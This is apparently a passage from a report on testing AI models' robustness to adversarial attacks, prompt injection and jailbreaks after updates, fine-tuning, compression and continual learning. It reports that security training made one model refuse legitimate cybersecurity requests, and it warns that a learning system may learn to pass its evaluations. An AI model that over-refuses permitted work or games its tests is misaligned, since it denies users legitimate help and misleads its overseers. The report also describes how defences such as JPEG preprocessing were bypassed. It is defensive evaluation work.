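Reflection's policy had smaller effects. In its version of AgentDojo, no model gained or lost more than about five tasks, or about five percentage points, when nobody attacked it. The image classifiers that Bunzel matched by architecture lost 8 to 14 points of clean accuracy when adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks. However, the policy only had to stop one fixed message, so stronger protection could lower clean performance more.

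A prompt injection can disrupt an agent's work without hijacking the agent, which may be enough for an attacker who only wants disruption. In Reflection's second test, based on the AgentDyn benchmark, no attack on GLM-5.3 achieved its goal, but the model's task success still fell from 85% to 80%.

Security training can also make a model refuse legitimate work. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6 and refuses malicious coding requests more reliably, but also refuses legitimate cybersecurity requests more often. Training against misuse by users, rather than against prompt injection, may have caused those refusals.

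### The latest models

Anthropic's browser tests show large improvements between models. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview. In June 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in resisting attacks on agents, and reported that it had the best result so far on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than its predecessors, including against jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get around a model's refusals.

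Gray Swan has continued its competition, with rounds up to August 2026. The later scenarios focus on irreversible harm, such as deleted data or unintended payments. A separate three-week contest offers prizes for injections against agents in their production harnesses, which should better show how deployed products withstand attack.

### Ability, security training or neither

Injected instructions can't do much harm unless the agent is able to follow instructions. This explains why capable models did worse in early tests, and why Nemotron does better than its task success would suggest. It does not explain why today's strongest models, which follow instructions better than the models of 2024, are often harder to hijack.

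Security training explains that change more convincingly. OpenAI's self-play experiment shows that the choice of training attacker affects robustness, and the differences between model families with similar GPQA scores also suggest that training is responsible. The improvement within Anthropic's family is harder to interpret because its more capable models may also have had better security training.

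The weak correlations in the competition and in INFUSE could mean that ability and vulnerability are unrelated, or that ability increases exposure but the developers of capable models offset the increase with more security training. Surveys of finished models cannot separate these explanations.

Changing one factor at a time is more informative. Reflection's policy reduced attack success against Inkling from 43.4% to 1.1% without changing its task success on untampered material, so a model can become much less vulnerable to at least that attack without becoming less able. To measure how much ability itself increases vulnerability, researchers would have to make a model more capable while keeping its security training the same.

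## Models that are updated after testing

A robustness result applies only to the version of the model that the testers attacked. Retraining moves the decision boundary, so an input whose margin was slightly above ε can end up slightly below it. Gains on other inputs can hide such losses in the average robust accuracy.

Suppose testers attack an old and a new classifier on the same 1,000 inputs. The old one resists attack on 600 inputs and the new one on 650.

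| | New one resists | New one fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old one resists | 550 | 50 | 600 |
| Old one fails | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

The update raised robust accuracy from 60% to 65%, but it also made 50 safe inputs vulnerable to attack. These inputs are called robustness negative flips. An ordinary negative flip is an input that the old version classified correctly and the new one gets wrong, without any attack.

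The developer may test the new classifier by replaying saved attacks that beat the old one. Those attacks cover only the 400 inputs on which the old classifier failed, so the replay misses all 50 new failures. It can also miss failures that the two versions share. If the saved attacks still work on only 150 of the 300 inputs where both versions are vulnerable, the developer will measure a robust accuracy of 85%, which is 20 points too high.

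### Flips in robust image classifiers

In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024), Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues measured how often such flips occur. They took seven robust CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench and treated replacing one with another as an update. They attacked 2,000 test images at a budget of 8/255, computing new attacks for each classifier.

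All 21 updates to a more robust classifier caused robustness negative flips, in which an image that was safe from attack under the old model becomes vulnerable under the new one. These flips affected 2.5% to 6.3% of the test images, with an average of 4.4%. In the worst case, 126 images became vulnerable and about 144 became safe, so robust accuracy rose only from 58.45% to 59.35%, a net gain of 18 images. An update that raised robust accuracy by 7.45 points still made 65 images vulnerable.

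Replacing a classifier with one that had higher clean accuracy caused ordinary negative flips on 1.3% to 4.1% of the images. The two kinds of flip hardly overlapped, since at most about 0.03% of the images went from withstanding attack to being misclassified without one. A developer who checks an update only on unmodified images would therefore miss nearly all the lost robustness.

These classifiers differ in architecture, training data and method, so each update was a complete replacement. A minor revision might flip fewer images. Some flips may also be measurement errors. If both classifiers share a weakness but the attack finds it only in the new one, the image still counts as a flip.

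### Training the new version to keep old strengths

An earlier method, positive-congruent training, reduces ordinary negative flips. It penalises the new model for giving different class scores from the old one, with a heavier penalty on training images that the old one classified correctly. It does not use attacked images.

The method that Angioni and colleagues propose, robustness-congruent adversarial training, starts from the new model and trains it further on attacked images. The loss for each image is

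γ · (classification loss) + α · (distance from the new model's original scores) + β · (distance from the old model's scores)

where the weights α, β and γ add up to 1, and the distance is half the sum of the squared differences between class scores. The α term preserves what the new model had gained. The β term pulls it towards the old model, but only when the old model classifies the attacked image correctly.

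The table gives averages for ten CIFAR-10 updates that improved both clean and robust accuracy. The researchers chose the ten with the most robustness negative flips. The third row shows the earlier method with attacked images added and its penalty unchanged.

| Update method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ordinary negative flips | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install the new model unchanged | 87.9% | 60.8% | 2.9% | 4.9% |
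| Positive-congruent training | 92.6% | 45.7% | 1.3% | 16.0% |
| The same with attacked images | 90.5% | 56.4% | 1.7% | 7.1% |
| Robustness-congruent training | 89.6% | 60.5% | 1.9% | 4.7% |

Positive-congruent training gave the highest clean accuracy and the fewest ordinary flips, but seriously damaged robustness. In one update, twelve passes through the data lowered robust accuracy from 59% to 16%. A developer who measured only clean accuracy and ordinary flips would have chosen this method.

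Robustness-congruent training avoided that damage but prevented few robustness flips on CIFAR-10. The average flip rate fell by only 0.2 points, and the rate rose in three of the ten updates. The standard error of each rate was about half a point. On ImageNet, at a perturbation budget of 4/255, the flip rate fell in all four of Angioni and colleagues' updates, from an average of 2.4% to 1.9%, and average robust accuracy rose from 47.8% to 49.2%. When the team applied the method to four updates in a row, each caused flips on 1.6% to 2.0% of the images.

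They also prove that a limit on flips need not slow learning. Let f* be the best function that respects the limit, and let B be the largest difference, for any function in the hypothesis space, between its average loss on the training data and its average loss on all data (its true loss). If the learner loosens the limit slightly to allow for sampling error, f* also meets it on the training data, so the learned function's training loss is no higher than that of f*. Each training loss is within B of the true loss, so the learned function's true loss is at most 2B higher than that of f*. B normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of training examples n grows.

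The theorem compares the learned function with the best function that respects the limit, which may be less robust on average than the best function without the limit. The proof also assumes that the old model is independent of the training data, but the old models in the CIFAR-10 experiments had learned from the same collection of images.

### Successive versions of language models

An update can improve one kind of robustness and worsen another. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compared successive versions of OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on three kinds of test. The misclassification tests put adversarial wording in the instructions or text of simple tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The jailbreak tests used prompts meant to elicit forbidden answers. In the hallucination tests, the model had to choose between a correct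 answer and a plausible false one.

Of three versions of GPT-3.5, the one from November 2023 resisted jailbreaks best and did worst on misclassification. It classified 18.9% of the film reviews correctly with ordinary instructions and 3.8% with adversarial ones. The other two versions scored 87.4% and 74.2% with ordinary instructions, and 55.6% and 43.0% with adversarial ones.

There are only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The model scored 18.9%, probably because it often gave no valid answer, and the researchers found that it often ignored the required format. Much of its apparent loss of robustness was therefore a loss of ordinary ability. Liu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's new safety systems caused the decline, but could not examine them.

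Later models have also improved on some tests and got worse on others. The newest of three GPT-4o versions generally resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessors. But accuracy on a language-inference task with adversarial instructions fell from 88.9% to 88.1% and then to 83.0% over the three versions. The newest 32-billion-parameter Qwen model refused plainly worded forbidden questions most often but was worse than earlier versions at resisting optimised jailbreaks.

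To look for a cause, the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on about 20,000 safety examples. The model became more resistant to all three jailbreak methods but did worse on three of the classification tasks. This experiment gives better evidence of the cause than a comparison of commercial versions, which may differ in many undisclosed ways.

The misclassification tests reused attacks built on other models, so they may miss failures specific to one version. A version could do well on these tests simply because the old attacks transfer poorly to it. The jailbreak methods, by contrast, refined their prompts against each target.

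Liu and colleagues also repeated the misclassification tests every week in early 2024. On 16 February, OpenAI redirected the general name "gpt-3.5-turbo" from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 one, so any application that used that name got a different model, even if its developer had changed nothing. Clean accuracy fell on three tasks that week and rose on a fourth.

### Fine-tuning for a harmless task

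Companies often fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on examples of their own task. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked clean and robust accuracy throughout fine-tuning in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*. They adapted a vision transformer pre-trained on 14 million images to five image collections, using seven fine-tuning methods. The attacker's budget was 1/255.

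On Caltech-256, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10%. It rose at first because a model must be able to classify an image correctly before it can do so under attack. After the peak, training increased the boundary error. Methods that changed parameters in or near the attention layers lost robustness somewhat more slowly than full fine-tuning. Accuracy on images in a different style, such as sketches, closely followed clean accuracy and did not show this trade-off.

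The paper's theoretical explanation is weaker. It adapts the task of Tsipras and colleagues and concludes that updating every weight lets a classifier rely on fainter features. In the calculation, however, full fine-tuning doubles every weight, which doesn't change the sign of the score, so every answer stays the same. The formula gives a different result because it counts the same features twice, as if they were independent.

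Fine-tuning can also weaken a language model's refusals. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two datasets of general questions and answers from which earlier researchers had removed all safety-related examples. After fine-tuning on either dataset, both models fulfilled substantially more of 440 unsafe requests than before. The requests were plainly worded, so the test measured lost refusals rather than resistance to a determined attacker.

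As a control, the team fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions. Llama then fulfilled far fewer unsafe requests than after training on the human-written answers. The content or style of the human-written answers, rather than fine-tuning itself, seems to cause most of the increase in unsafe responses.

### Compression

Developers often compress a finished model to run it on cheaper hardware. Quantization does this by storing the weights with fewer bits. AWQ, one quantization method, protects the weights that most influence the output. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after quantization, with 300 prompts per test.

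| Version | Follows instructions | Complies with deceptive requests | Fulfils unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 83.3% | 42.7% | 14.7% |
| 8 bits | 80.3% | 47.0% | 13.3% |
| AWQ | 77.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% |
| 4 bits | 82.3% | 53.7% | 19.0% |

The 4-bit version followed instructions almost as well as the original but complied with deceptive requests 11 percentage points more often. Someone who tested only instruction-following would have chosen it over the other compressed versions. The 4.3-point rise in unsafe answers could easily be due to chance with 300 prompts, but the 11-point rise is less likely to be. On multiple-choice tests, the 4-bit version scored 4.4 points lower on general knowledge and no lower on truthfulness, so these tests would not have revealed the change in behaviour.

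Other studies found that compression can make models more resistant to attack. In *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025), Fang, Ding and colleagues attacked the prompts of code-writing models with between 350 million and 33 billion parameters. The quantized model was more resilient in 51.59% of the experiments and the original in 42.86%. *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (2025) cites an ImageNet study in which networks with fewer bits were more robust to adversarial attacks but less robust to natural faults such as noise.

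The ImageNet result needs checking before anyone relies on it. If the compressed network also rounds its activations, gradient attacks may fail because of the rounding, making the network look more robust than it is. Whether compression raises or lowers robustness seems to depend on the model, the compression method and the kind of attack, and a developer cannot predict it from the original model's score.

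### Systems that learn during use

Most deployed models have fixed weights between releases, but a continual learning system keeps changing its weights as it works. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that a safety evaluation of such a system gradually stops being valid. Its main example is a coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. Most people who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant learns to refuse less often, even without an attack.

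This is an argument rather than a measured result, and according to the post, continual learning in leading models is probably some way off. The post distinguishes changes to the weights from a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, which does not change the weights. A developer can delete a harmful document from that memory but has no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

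Research on forgetting supports part of the argument. Networks trained on a new task often get worse at an old one. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) describes the new training as an unintended attack on the old knowledge, because it tends to change the weights in directions that especially harm performance on the old task. Such directions are too rare for this to happen by chance. The "attack" is on the weights, so the result concerns lost ability rather than resistance to altered inputs.

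The loss can be avoided. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) adds three components to existing continual-learning methods, one of which smooths the model's response around each example. In most cases, these additions improved accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks, while clean accuracy stayed competitive or rose.

### Rebuilding the attack

To test an updated model properly, testers have to compute new attacks against it, with at least as much effort as they spent on the old one. Attacks saved from the earlier test are still useful as a quick first check, because any that succeed prove the updated model is vulnerable. They can also serve as starting points for the new search.

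The testers then need to check that the gradients still help the attack find inputs the model gets wrong. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways in which a defence can make gradients unreliable for an attack. An operation such as rounding may have no useful gradient, random steps may make the gradient differ from run to run, and a very long computation may make it vanish or explode. An update can accidentally introduce any of these problems.

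They also list warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the gradients beats one that has it.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some inputs.

Of nine defences presented at one 2018 conference, seven relied on such effects. Athalye and colleagues broke six of them completely and one partially.

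Image compression is a typical case. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a team that recommended compressing every image as a JPEG before classification, which seemed a very effective defence. Another team then bypassed it entirely by writing a version of JPEG compression that gradients could pass through. If a developer added JPEG compression in an update and reran the old attack script, robust accuracy would appear to rise sharply.

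### Comparing versions input by input

Testers should attack the old and new versions on the same inputs and record each result, because the two averages don't show which results changed. They should also try each successful new attack on the old version. If it works there too, the earlier test missed a weakness that already existed. Running the same attack twice on the old version, from different random starting points, shows how many results change because of the attack's randomness rather than the update.

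Matching the inputs also makes the comparison more precise. In the example with 1,000 inputs, robust accuracy rose by 5 points. The 95% confidence interval for that rise, calculated from the 100 gains and 50 losses, is about 2.6 to 7.4 points. If the testers had only the two totals and treated them as separate samples, the interval would be 0.8 to 9.2 points. For the flip rate of 5%, the interval is about 3.8% to 6.5%.

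Angioni and colleagues estimated uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the test inputs, allowing repeats, and measures how much the result varies. This captures random variation in the choice of test inputs, but not in training. In the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues report, Llama fulfilled either 73% or 82% of the unsafe requests after four passes through the same data, depending on the random seed. The models also chose their words partly at random, so even repeated tests of one fine-tuned model gave different scores.

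A company that releases one model can repeat the test on that model. Researchers who claim that a training method preserves robustness need several training runs, because with only one, a favorable random seed could hide the fact that the method reduces robustness.

### When a smaller test is enough

The case for a full retest is strongest when an update changes how the model responds to inputs in ways that nobody can bound. Such updates include retraining, fine-tuning, a new architecture and heavy model compression. A new preprocessing step, such as image compression, also counts because the attack has to be adapted to it. An agent needs a full retest after gaining a new tool or source of text, even if its weights are the same. A revised system prompt also matters, since Reflection's short policy changed attack success on one model by more than 40 points.

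A smaller test may be enough when the developer can show that little has changed. If faster software produces exactly the same outputs, including on adversarial inputs, the old result still holds. If a new tool is available in only one part of a product, testers can focus on that part, as long as text from the tool cannot reach the other parts.

Testers can also save effort by choosing which inputs to test. In the worked example, all the negative flips are among the 600 inputs on which the old version resisted attack, so testers looking only for negative flips can skip the other 400. But they would then miss the 100 gains and could not calculate the new robust accuracy. Random samples need to be fairly large, because if 1% of inputs have flipped, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance.

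Whether a full test is worth its cost depends on what a failure would cost. Suppose an update has a 10% chance of opening a weakness that would cause $100,000 of damage, and a $5,000 test would find it 70% of the time. The test is worth running because it prevents $7,000 of damage on average. It would not be worth running for a photo-sorting app in which the weakness would cause $10,000 of damage, because it would prevent only $700 on average. Strong attacks can be expensive, as the retrained Go adversaries were, but a company can share some of the cost by entering its models in recurring injection competitions.

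### Certificates and triggers

Certificates do not depend on an attack, so an outdated attack does not affect them. Each certificate covers one version of a model, but testers can automatically recompute it for an updated version, and sometimes they can reuse the original.

The linear classifier with weights 2, −1 and 1 gives one input a score of 0.8, which an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can lower to 0.4. If quantization then changes each weight by at most 0.05, and every input number stays between 0 and 1, the score changes by at most 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. The quantized classifier's score under attack is therefore at least 0.25, so the attacker still cannot change its answer on this input.

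In a deep network, the effect of small changes to the weights can grow from layer to layer, so the same reasoning often gives a bound too loose to be useful. Certificates also need a precise limit on how much an attacker can change the input, so they suit small changes to pixels much better than prompt injections.

For other systems, a release process can automatically block a new version until it has been tested if its weights, numerical precision, preprocessing, system prompt or list of tools differ from those of the last tested version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests a similar rule for systems that learn during use, which would be evaluated again if they drifted beyond a measurable distance from their tested state. Nobody has yet worked out which distance to use. Even small changes to the weights, such as those made by fine-tuning, can alter behaviour a great deal.

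The post also warns that a system which learns from its evaluations may learn to pass them. Testers could avoid this by evaluating a frozen copy of the system and keeping the test data out of training.

Automatic triggers for retesting work only for changes that the developer can see. A company that rents a model under a general name, such as GPT-3.5, should either keep using a fixed version or run a small test on a schedule. A stronger attack can invalidate an old result even when the model has not changed, so the publication of one should also trigger a retest.

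### What law and standards require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take appropriate measures against adversarial examples. The EU is phasing in these duties. Under Article 43, a system that has passed its conformity assessment needs a new one after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

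This definition of a substantial modification is somewhat circular for robustness, because a provider may not know whether an update has affected compliance until someone attacks the new version. A careful provider would therefore test the update before deciding whether it was substantial.

The Act provides for systems that learn during use. If the provider specified the changes in advance and documented them for the initial assessment, they do not count as a substantial modification. This avoids a new assessment after each such change, but the first assessment has to cover versions that do not yet exist.

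The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and it requires providers of the most powerful ones, those with "systemic risk", to carry out and document adversarial testing. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. Fraser and colleagues weakened their models' refusals with fewer than 15,000 examples, so computation is a poor guide to whether a modified model needs testing.

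In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration accepts "predetermined change control plans" for medical devices that use AI. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published a more general, voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It recommends testing AI systems before deployment and regularly during operation, but does not specify that testers should rebuild their attacks for each version or count negative flips.
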